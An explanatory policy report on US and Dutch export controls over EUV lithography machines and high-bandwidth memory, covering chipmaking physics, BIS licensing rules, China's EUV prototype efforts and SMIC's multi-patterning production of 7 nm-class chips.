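# US export controls on EUV lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and proposals to let regulators act before violations occur

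## What the machines and memory do, and how the United States controls them

Chinese companies cannot legally buy two of the goods that the best artificial intelligence (AI) chips depend on. One is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest features on a chip and is made only by ASML, a Dutch company. The other is advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside a processor and feed it data very fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces the US controls on these and other "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

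BIS mostly restricts a type of product or a named company, and its critics think it gets there late. Some proposals in Washington would have it act sooner, on intelligence about a risk, without waiting for proof that anyone has broken a rule. Greater flexibility for BIS, in this debate, means faster and earlier restriction. (Some people use the same phrase for looser controls, which is close to the opposite.)

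BIS says China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to use commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes, so controls on military buyers alone would not address this concern.

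### Printing a chip

A chip begins as a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. The factory covers it with a thin film and then with photoresist, a coating that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects light through a plate that carries the pattern (the mask, or reticle), and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. Where light hits the usual kind of resist, the coating becomes soluble and washes off. The factory then etches the pattern into the film and makes transistors by bombarding particular spots with ions, which sets how well those spots conduct electricity. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, says the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months.

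Each pass makes one layer, and a complete chip takes 100 passes or more, by ASML's count. The factory chooses a machine for each layer based on how small its features are. Even the most advanced plants use EUV only for the most intricate layers and print the rest with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A country without EUV therefore lacks one of several kinds of machine, but that kind determines how small the smallest features can be.

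Wavelength matters because light spreads out when it passes through small openings, and the images of two lines that are too close together merge. Shorter waves spread less, so chipmakers have moved to shorter wavelengths in steps that ASML's *Light and lasers* describes. Blue light from mercury lamps, at 436 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), could print features of about 1,000 nm. Chipmakers then moved to ultraviolet lamps at 365 nm, lasers at 248 nm and 193 nm, and finally EUV at 13.5 nm.

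The relation between light and feature size is a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps, or about the width of a single line. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process, such as the resist and the angle at which the light arrives. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

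Immersion DUV lithography is the best that 193 nm light can do. The machine shines the light through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lifts the numerical aperture to 1.35. Without the water, it could not get above 1, as ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains. With a k1 of 0.28, a realistic value for production:

0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

ASML's published specification for one of its immersion machines matches this result, giving a resolution of 40 nm, or 38 nm with a special two-point illumination. At the physical limit of k1, the formula still gives almost 36 nm, so better resists and masks can improve the resolution of a single exposure by only a few more nanometres.

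An EUV machine has much weaker optics by this measure, with a numerical aperture of 0.33 in the standard model. It wins anyway. The aperture is about four times smaller than in an immersion machine, but the wavelength is fourteen times shorter, and k1 can even be a little more relaxed:

0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 13 nm for the standard machines. A newer series raises the numerical aperture to 0.55 and prints at 8 nm. To reach 13 nm with 193 nm light, an immersion machine at the limit of k1 would need a numerical aperture of about 3.7, far higher than any existing machine has.

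(None of these figures match the "7 nm" or "3 nm" in the names of chip generations. The standard EUV machine, with its 13 nm resolution, prints the base layers of both. The names once tracked the size of a real feature and now serve as labels, with a smaller number for a denser and faster chip.)

A factory without EUV can get below the 40 nm limit by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser patterning steps, as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has done. The extra steps take time and add defects. A factory cannot easily build its own EUV machine, however. Most materials, including glass, absorb EUV light, so the optics are mirrors in a vacuum, each with over 100 layers and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The light source drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second, each 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, and hits each bead with two laser pulses.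 The first flattens the bead and the second turns it into a plasma that glows at the right wavelength. ASML spent more than €6 billion and 17 years on the research.

### High-bandwidth memory

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, sits on separate chips some distance from the processor, and data travels between them through a fairly narrow connection. HBM makes that connection shorter and wider. The manufacturer stacks several memory dies (pieces of patterned silicon) and connects them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. A logic die at the bottom of the stack handles the data going to and from the processor. The stack and the processor then sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with room for far more parallel connections than a circuit board has. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, credit the chip firm AMD with the key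 steps of this design and its South Korean partner, SK hynix, with the first HBM chip, in 2013.

High-bandwidth memory gets its speed mainly from its number of connections. A stack of HBM3, the 2022 generation, has 1,024 data pins that each carry 6.4 gigabits a second, for a total of 819 gigabytes a second. A standard DDR5 memory module provides 51. Both figures come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a 2026 paper by Ma and Patterson of Google. HBM4, new in 2026, has twice as many pins and exceeds 2,000 gigabytes a second per stack. An AI accelerator (a processor package for AI work) carries several stacks. Nvidia's H100 has five, and its current Rubin generation has eight.

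Running even a small language model shows why an accelerator needs so much memory bandwidth. A model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one) for one user, the accelerator has to read all 16 gigabytes from memory, and it does about two operations with each parameter.

- An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second at best, so the reading takes about 4.8 milliseconds.
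- It can do almost 990 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes about 0.016 milliseconds.

The arithmetic units spend more than 99 percent of the time waiting for data from memory. Halving the memory bandwidth would nearly double the time per token, while doubling the arithmetic speed would barely change it.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy. It needs around 4,700 for a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which sends each token through only a small part of its parameters. On a single machine with eight H100s, that model used roughly 0.6 percent of the available arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek reached 20–25 percent by spreading the work over 144 accelerators.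 Yuan and Long are arguing for a rival chip without HBM, so they have a reason to emphasize the waste, but they take their ratios of arithmetic to bandwidth from manufacturers' data sheets.

Memory also has to hold the model. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 gigabytes even in compressed form, and an H100 has 80, so an operator must buy at least five H100s just to hold it.

By Ma and Patterson's figures, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors (on one standard measure) rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Engineers have called this gap the "memory wall" since the 1990s. Training a model or reading in a long prompt handles many tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed is often the limit there instead of memory bandwidth. Systems also don't always use all the bandwidth they have. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests with one user and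 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, in which the H100 reached only 27 percent of its peak bandwidth and a much cheaper Nvidia card reached 81 percent. The 4.8 milliseconds above is therefore a best case, and for small jobs slow software can matter more than slow memory. The case for HBM is much stronger for large services with many users, and every major AI chipmaker, including Huawei, uses it.

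Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, had 10 percent of the overall DRAM market and does not appear in the HBM figures. In October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company plans to start making HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output works so far. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume.

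HBM is made separately from the processor. One company makes the memory stacks, another makes the logic dies, and a packaging plant joins them at the end. A government can therefore block the stacks without restricting the other components. According to Grunewald and Akula, the stacks account for half the cost of producing an AI chip.

### One export, step by step

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and for most of the years in between, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. The 2018 act gave the controls a permanent legal basis. It also frees BIS from the usual duty to collect public comments before a rule takes effect. BIS put its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 into effect before the comment period ended, in part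 to keep buyers from stockpiling.

Suppose a South Korean company wants to ship HBM stacks from its plant in Korea to an AI chip designer in Shanghai. No American firm takes part, and the goods never pass through the United States.

US export rules cover goods on American soil, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods with enough controlled American content. The Korean stacks may fit none of these descriptions, but they can still come under US rules through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad. The rule can apply if a product is made directly from particular American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment was produced that way. Memory plants in Korea run partly on American tools, so the second condition is hard for them to avoid.

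The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products and its own destinations or buyers. In 2020 BIS extended it to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. BIS added two more versions in 2022, for advanced computing. In 2024 it went further for chipmaking equipment, so a foreign machine can now fall under US rules because it contains a chip made with US technology. Grunewald and Akula, who want tighter controls, think this captures the whole supply chain outside China. On paper it does, but the 2024 version exempts companies headquartered in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose own controls resemble the American ones. The most important foreign toolmakers are in Japan and the Netherlands.

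Whether a shipment that comes under the rules needs a licence depends first on how the item is classified on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. The exporter normally classifies the item. Lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment come under 3B001, for instance, and the most advanced computing chips come under 3A090. HBM above a threshold that BIS set in December 2024 also comes under 3A090. Most ordinary goods match no entry and can go to most buyers without a licence.

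Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important for advanced chips is country group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has around two dozen members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An exporter needs a licence to send a stack of high-bandwidth memory to Shanghai, but not to Germany. A licence may still be needed when the buyer's address is outside China, because some provisions also depend on where the buyer has its headquarters.

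Exporters need a licence to send specified items to foreign parties on the Entity List, which BIS maintains. For many of these parties, the requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including goods not on the control list. A committee chaired by BIS decides who is listed. Its other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. It does not have to show that a company has broken any law. The Congressional Research Service describes the list as covering parties that are involved, or have the potential to be involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. On its face, this standard already allows BIS to act on a risk.

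The list is weak because it restricts companies by name. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that a listing covered only parts of a firm and the subsidiaries it named. Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium of the Chinese government in November 2020, and reportedly transferred some research teams and chip design skills with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying technology from American and other foreign firms. BIS had also left CXMT off the list, although the company was leading China's efforts to make HBM.

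The buyer's intended use can trigger a licence requirement for any item subject to US rules. Since 2022, the uses that do so have included supercomputers in China and the production of advanced chips there. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support certain chip production in China, even when the goods are foreign. Much of this depends on what the exporter knows. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt a closer look at a customer, but a seller who did not know the real end use has a fair defence.

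The Korean company needs a licence if its stacks are above the threshold, unless one of the exceptions in the regulations applies. One exception, for certain chips, lets the exporter notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to hear whether it may ship without a licence. Another covers chipmaking equipment for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. Neither is much help to a company selling bare memory stacks to Shanghai.

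BIS reviews the company's licence application together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If they disagree, the case can go to a series of increasingly senior committees and finally to the President. An executive order gives BIS 90 days to decide the application or refer it to the President. Applications to export advanced chips and the tools to make them to China face a presumption of denial, a policy of refusing unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant the licence. Officials told the GAO that applicants can overcome the presumption case by case, with enough justification and evidence. Because it is a policy rather than a prohibition, an administration can also apply it more or less strictly without any new law.

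The licensing process begins when an exporter concludes that a shipment needs a licence. If the item falls just below a threshold, or the buyer is a new, unlisted company, there is no application to review, and BIS may never hear of a sale between two foreign countries. BIS has to find out that a sale is coming before it can write a rule, list the buyer, or tell a single supplier by letter that a particular export now needs a licence, as it did in 2026 with tools for the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong.

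## The refusal to sell EUV machines to China

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The Dutch government stopped the sales by letting an export licence lapse in 2019, after American pressure. BIS played at most an indirect role.

That pressure began in 2018, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to send an EUV machine to China, and in 2019 the government did not renew the one it had. The renewal then stayed under review with no decision date, according to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, and observers generally assumed the hold was indefinite.

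By leaving the licence under review, the Dutch could refuse the sale without having to announce a ban on a large trading partner or show that any Chinese company had misused a machine. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls this a ban, and in effect it is one. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the decision came from Washington and how much from Dutch judgement, because the government publishes no reasons when a licence lapses.

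The refusal came early in the technology's life. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and it told Reuters that the first commercial chips followed only in 2019, the year the licence lapsed. The Dutch therefore withheld the machines before any Chinese factory had one, because of what China might do with them later. BIS imposed its own sweeping controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022. In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed informally to restrict lithography tools above certain performance levels.

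### What the controls cover

The Dutch could block the sale without writing a new rule because EUV machines were already on a control list. The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that agree on which dual-use goods to control. Members copy its entries into their own law, and sellers then need their government's permission to export those goods. Each government decides for itself which exports to allow, and the list doesn't ban any exports or single out China.

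The European Union copies the Wassenaar entries into Annex I of its dual-use regulation. Anything in the annex needs a licence to leave the EU, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export-software company AEB. BIS does the same in the United States. Its *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) revised 22 entries to match Wassenaar decisions, including 3B001, which covers chipmaking equipment.

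The Netherlands also keeps a national list of chipmaking equipment, but the refusal does not depend on it. The first version, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared four years after the licence lapsed and covers only equipment that the EU entries leave out. The lithography machines on the current version, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), all use light of 193 nm or longer, so EUV machines are not on it.

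National rules have mattered more for the smaller items related to the machine. In 2023 the Dutch began requiring export licences for EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off a mask. The EU added pellicles and EUV masks to its own control list in November 2025, and on 20 November 2026 it added more equipment for EUV lithography and EUV masks. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions tools for developing and inspecting the masks.

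Some of these additions go beyond what Wassenaar as a whole has agreed. Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member. The European Commission (2025) blamed the difficulty of reaching decisions on Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine, and EU governments accepted further controls among themselves in May 2025. The legal basis for refusing China the machine is therefore older and supported by more countries than the basis for refusing some of the supplies.

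The American list is more detailed. Provision 3B001.f.1.a covers any wafer scanner with a source wavelength shorter than 193 nm. This definition is hard to get around because ASML cannot adjust an EUV machine to fall just outside it. The provision for older machines is easier to avoid because it requires both a resolution of 45 nm or less and an alignment error of 1.5 nm or less. An immersion DUV machine with slightly worse alignment comes under a different entry.

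These are the main EUV items on the current list, as the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets them out. The last column gives the government whose decision matters most in practice. (D:5 is the group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.)

| Item | US entry | Where the US requires a licence | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EUV machine | 3B001.f.1.a | D:5 and Macau | The Netherlands |
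| Parts specially designed for it | 3B001 (heading) | As for the machine | The country that makes the part, such as Germany for Zeiss optics |
| Mask blanks | 3B001.j | China and many other countries | The exporter's country |
| Finished masks | 3B001.q | All countries, with an exception for partners | The exporter's country |
| Pellicles, and tools for making pellicles, coating mask blanks and processing EUV resist | 3B001.k to n | D:5 and Macau | The exporter's country |
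| Mask inspection tools | 3B002.c | D:5 and Macau | The exporter's country |
| Software to develop or build the machine | 3D992 | D:5 and Macau | The Netherlands, for ASML's software |
| Software to run the machine | 3D002 | Nearly all countries | The Netherlands, for ASML's software |
| Software to design EUV mask patterns | 3D003 | Nearly all countries | The exporter's country |
| Technology (know-how, drawings, process data) | 3E001 and 3E992 | Depends on the equipment | The Netherlands for ASML, Germany for Zeiss |
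| Servicing | No entry of its own | Through parts, software, technology and people | The Netherlands for ASML's staff, the US for Americans |

An EUV mask blank is an unpatterned plate coated with a mirror made of many layers of molybdenum and silicon. The United States requires a licence to export finished EUV masks to more countries than it does for the machines that use them. The mask control is one of a set of worldwide controls that BIS coordinated with other governments and announced in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). An exporter does not need a licence if the destination has adopted equivalent controls. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2024), welcomed this exemption.

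Several controls can apply to servicing. An engineer on a service visit brings spare parts, software and technical knowledge, and each of these can need a licence. The licence rule for Americans who support chip production in China can also apply, and the EU regulation provides for controls on technical assistance. But ASML has had no EUV machines to service in China, because no Chinese factory has one.

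The Dutch licence determines whether a complete machine can be exported to China. The American entry covers the same machine, but BIS exempted Dutch companies from the 2024 version of its foreign direct product rule. Reuters's July 2026 statement that the United States had barred China from buying EUV machines is therefore more accurate politically than legally.

The US has some leverage over Dutch exports because Cymer, a company in California, makes light sources for ASML's machines. The American Enterprise Institute suggests using such components to extend US rules to Dutch equipment if diplomacy fails. Its proposal is aimed at older DUV machines, and the US and Dutch governments already agree that EUV machines should not be sold to China.

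### Why the control has held

Buyers get around many export controls by finding another seller or buying through a middleman. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines, and a middleman is not much use because its most advanced EUV systems are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. Reuters puts the price at around $250 million, and the American Enterprise Institute gives a range of $150 million to $400 million for a machine with over 100,000 parts.

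Very few companies buy EUV machines. The main customers are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, all in countries that cooperate with Washington. ASML knows them well, so an order from an unknown trading company would stand out. If one of these customers transferred a machine to someone else, ASML's engineers would probably notice the next time they came to work on it.

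The need for ASML's engineers is also a reason not to steal an EUV machine. Immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does the work on site. There is no equivalent figure for EUV machines, but they are more complicated and probably need ASML at least as much. Without that support, a very expensive machine diverted to a Chinese factory could stop working.

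It has also helped that the refusal came early. China has several hundred DUV machines because ASML sold them legally for years before the rules tightened, and SMIC used such machines to make its 7 nm chips without EUV. Governments now argue about whether to stop supplying and repairing that fleet. China has no EUV fleet, so that question does not arise, and no Chinese factory has years of experience running EUV machines.

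Money probably explains some of the Dutch patience. ASML lost the Chinese market for its best product but kept selling China its older ones, and China still accounted for roughly 16 percent of its net sales in the first half of 2026. Washington now wants to restrict more of that trade, and the Dutch are much less willing to agree. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that they oppose a US bill called the MATCH Act, backed by other EU governments.

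The refusal to sell seems to have had an effect. Three people with knowledge of China's own EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Their account comes from the side with the least reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, but it covers the restrictions as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of withholding EUV machines.

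### China's own machine

China has built its EUV project with people and parts, which are much easier to move than 180-ton machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the company's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, only two of them for most of the central claims, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government responded to its questions.

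The team salvaged components for the prototype from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype also uses export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. Around 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each graduate's desk, and those who succeed get a bonus.

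The control lists have kept whole EUV machines out of China, but not all of their parts. A single component can fit in a crate, may have changed hands several times, and looks like an ordinary spare for an older tool. The American Enterprise Institute notes that assembling a lithography machine from pieces is much harder than buying one, but the parts still gave the Shenzhen team a start.

Knowledge has been even harder to restrict. In 2019 China began aggressively recruiting chip experts who worked abroad. Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), and recruits also got help buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers were the best targets, because they knew a great deal and faced fewer professional constraints. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues inside the facility who were also using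 aliases. Lin Nan, who had led light-source technology at ASML, moved to a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

The control lists cover technology, but licence requirements do not work well for knowledge that retired engineers remember. ASML binds its staff to confidentiality, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them once they leave. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and went on working in Beijing, with support from the Chinese government, according to court documents. The Dutch government is now developing rules on personnel screening for institutions that hold sensitive knowledge. One China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) called the affair a "massive security failure"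 by the Dutch.

The recruitment drive and the refusal date from the same year, and some critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own technology. The Congressional Research Service describes this argument but also notes that China's 2014 national chip policy already aimed for world leadership in every part of the supply chain by 2030. China therefore wanted its own lithography industry regardless of the refusal. The refusal probably made the EUV work more urgent, though nobody can say how many years it sped that work up by.

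#### Light, chips and volume

Reports of Chinese "breakthroughs" in EUV can mean that China has produced the light, printed a working chip with it, or run a machine day after day at a price and speed a factory can accept. People who give dates for China's success are often referring to different milestones.

China can produce EUV light. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that he would judge progress by how powerful, reliable and clean the light source is. The Shenzhen team failed to build a machine as small as ASML's, so it built one many times larger to get more power. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor.

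A light source displayed publicly in late 2026 gives a better idea of how far China still has to go. The prototype, from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, has an output of 15 watts, Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, while ASML's production machines use several hundred. A weaker source has to shine on each wafer for longer to give the resist the dose of light it needs, so the factory makes fewer chips. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) adds the company's own figure of more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Exhibition staff expected mass production of the light source alone in three to five years, and Langdao has not shown a complete lithography machine.

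In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho suggested that such announcements have a political motive, which is to convince Washington that its restrictions are pointless and that it may as well lift them. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Both explanations fit Langdao, which displayed its product, but they fit Shenzhen less well, because people there worked under false names and were not supposed to mention their work.

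Nobody has reported a working chip from a Chinese EUV machine. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had produced no chips. The prototype's weak point is its optics, because the Shenzhen researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. A research institute in Changchun got the light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025, but the optics still need a lot of work. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

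There is no comparable official date for volume production. The experts in Jo's article doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. This may be consistent with the 2030 date, because a laboratory could print a few working chips in 2030 and still be years away from a machine that a chipmaker would want to buy. ASML needed 18 years to get from its first working prototype to commercial chips. China should need less, since it has former ASML staff and a finished product to copy, and Koch thinks only the timing is uncertain. But even in the older DUV technology, China makes five machines a year to ASML's 130, by James's figures.

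## SMIC's advanced chips made without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has sold 7 nm-class chips since 2022. It prints them on immersion DUV machines, with extra work on each wafer to make up for the lack of EUV. Analysts disagree about how much that work costs and how many AI accelerators SMIC can make this way.

### Printing lines closer than the light allows

With its half-pitch of 38 to 40 nm, an immersion machine can print lines 76 to 80 nm apart in one exposure, measured from one line to the next. SMIC's newest process has wires 32.5 nm apart. To make them, the factory turns each printed line into two, and then into four:

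1. The machine prints coarse temporary lines, called mandrels.
2. The factory coats the wafer with a thin film, which covers the sides of the mandrels as well as their tops.
3. It etches straight down until the film remains only on the sides. Each mandrel now has a thin wall, or spacer, on its left and right.
4. It removes the mandrels. There are now two spacers for every printed line, and they serve as the mask for etching the layer below.

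If the factory stops here, the process is called double patterning, and it can place lines no closer than 38 or 40 nm apart. For quadruple patterning, the factory uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which halves the distance again. Both methods produce long parallel stripes, so SMIC needs further exposures to cut the stripes into separate wires.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team (the teardown laboratory of SemiAnalysis), Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined slices of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip under an electron microscope. SMIC makes this chip on N+3, its third 7 nm-class process. The distances between lines on the chip show where SMIC needed the extra steps.

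| Layer of the chip | Distance between lines | Patterning needed with 193 nm light |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins (ridges that carry the current) | About 32 nm | Quadruple |
| Lowest wires | 32.5 nm | Quadruple |
| Second and third wire layers | 38 and 40 nm | Double |
| Fourth wire layer | 44 nm | Double |
| Fifth to seventh wire layers | 80–82 nm | Single exposure |
| Eighth to twelfth wire layers | 128–148 nm | Single exposure |

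SMIC seems to have designed the chip around these limits, with two layers right at the edge of double patterning and three at the edge of a single exposure. (The press often describes the method as exposing a layer up to four times, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* does. The pattern in the finished chip fits spacers better.)

For comparison, STEEL Team and colleagues cut open a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. SMIC's process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as N6's 108 million. But TSMC's lowest wires are more widely spaced, about 40 nm apart, and need no quadruple patterning. SMIC also gained density through design, for instance by putting a contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. The analysis firm TechInsights, quoted by heise online, found that N+3,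 sometimes called "5 nm", is significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

### Misalignment, time and money

Spacers align automatically with the mandrels, which is a big advantage over repeated exposures. The cuts, and the connections to the layers above and below, still have to be positioned accurately. N+3's lowest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, so the gaps between them are about 10 nm. Suppose two masks each align to the same earlier layer with an error of 1.5 nm. If the errors are independent, the mismatch between the masks is √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 nm. With an error of 2.4 nm, the mismatch is 3.4 nm, a third of the gap. Whether the export rules restrict an immersion machine depends on alignment error in this range.

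The wires' uneven width is also typical of the method, because a mandrel that is slightly too wide or too narrow shifts both of its spacers.

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The estimate is based on a 7 nm chip needing more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which SMIC has to double or quadruple. Counting steps alone gives a smaller increase, because doubling 12 of 80 steps adds 15 percent and quadrupling them adds 45 percent. The institute's range could still be right for immersion scanners alone, since many of the 80 steps can run on simpler scanners. Using spacers also shifts much of the extra time to deposition and etching tools, which scanner hours don't include.

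Estimates of the financial cost are less well supported. According to the same study, SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields (the share of dies that work) as low as 20 percent. Both figures come from a March 2025 trade-press report, published before SMIC had finished developing the process.

Equal density also does not make Huawei's chips equally fast or efficient. The fastest core on the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer arithmetic on one watt. Apple has access to newer TSMC processes, but STEEL Team and colleagues attribute some of the gap to Huawei's core design.

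### Good dies per wafer

Defects hurt AI accelerators more than phone chips because accelerator dies are so large. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, engineers estimate the number of whole dies that fit with:

candidate dies = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to the research group Epoch AI. On a standard 300 mm wafer:

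70,686 ÷ 665 − 942 ÷ 36.5 ≈ 106 − 26 = 80 candidate dies

TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent in February 2025, up from 20 percent a year earlier. If these are yields per die, a wafer gives 16 good dies at 20 percent and 32 at 40 percent, enough for 8 and 16 accelerators respectively. A million accelerators would take 125,000 wafers at the lower yield and 62,500 at the higher, not counting packaging losses.

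Huawei was aiming for a yield of 60 percent, but reports of 20 percent persist. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, miss their targets, although Cambricon could sell some of them as slower products. TrendForce puts yields at around 20 percent for both SMIC's N+3 process and its successor, N+4. It says most Chinese AI chip designers therefore use the older N+2, which is cheaper for volume production.

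Huawei can also get more from a wafer by making the dies smaller. Its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm², and the formula gives 143 candidates per wafer. The yield should rise too. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the chance that a die has none is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. A process that yields 20 percent at 665 mm² has about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, so it should yield 38 percent at 400 mm². One that yields 40 percent should reach 58 percent. The wafer then gives about 54 or 82 good dies. Each accelerator has 40 percent less logic silicon than a 910C, but the total area of working silicon per wafer doubles in the first case and rises by about half in the second.

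This may help explain a disagreement about N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that SMIC makes good phone chips on N+3 but argues that low yields rule the process out for much larger data-centre chips. Epoch AI says SMIC makes the Ascend 950's dies on N+3 and that one version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Smaller dies make that more plausible, as does a customer that will accept a poor yield because it cannot go to TSMC.

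### Estimates of SMIC's output

Nobody outside China knows how many advanced wafers SMIC produces. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a republished Nikkei article, quotes two people as saying that China makes fewer than 20,000 and wants to reach 100,000 in one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* interprets these as monthly figures. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that SMIC alone will have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and they call that estimate conservative.

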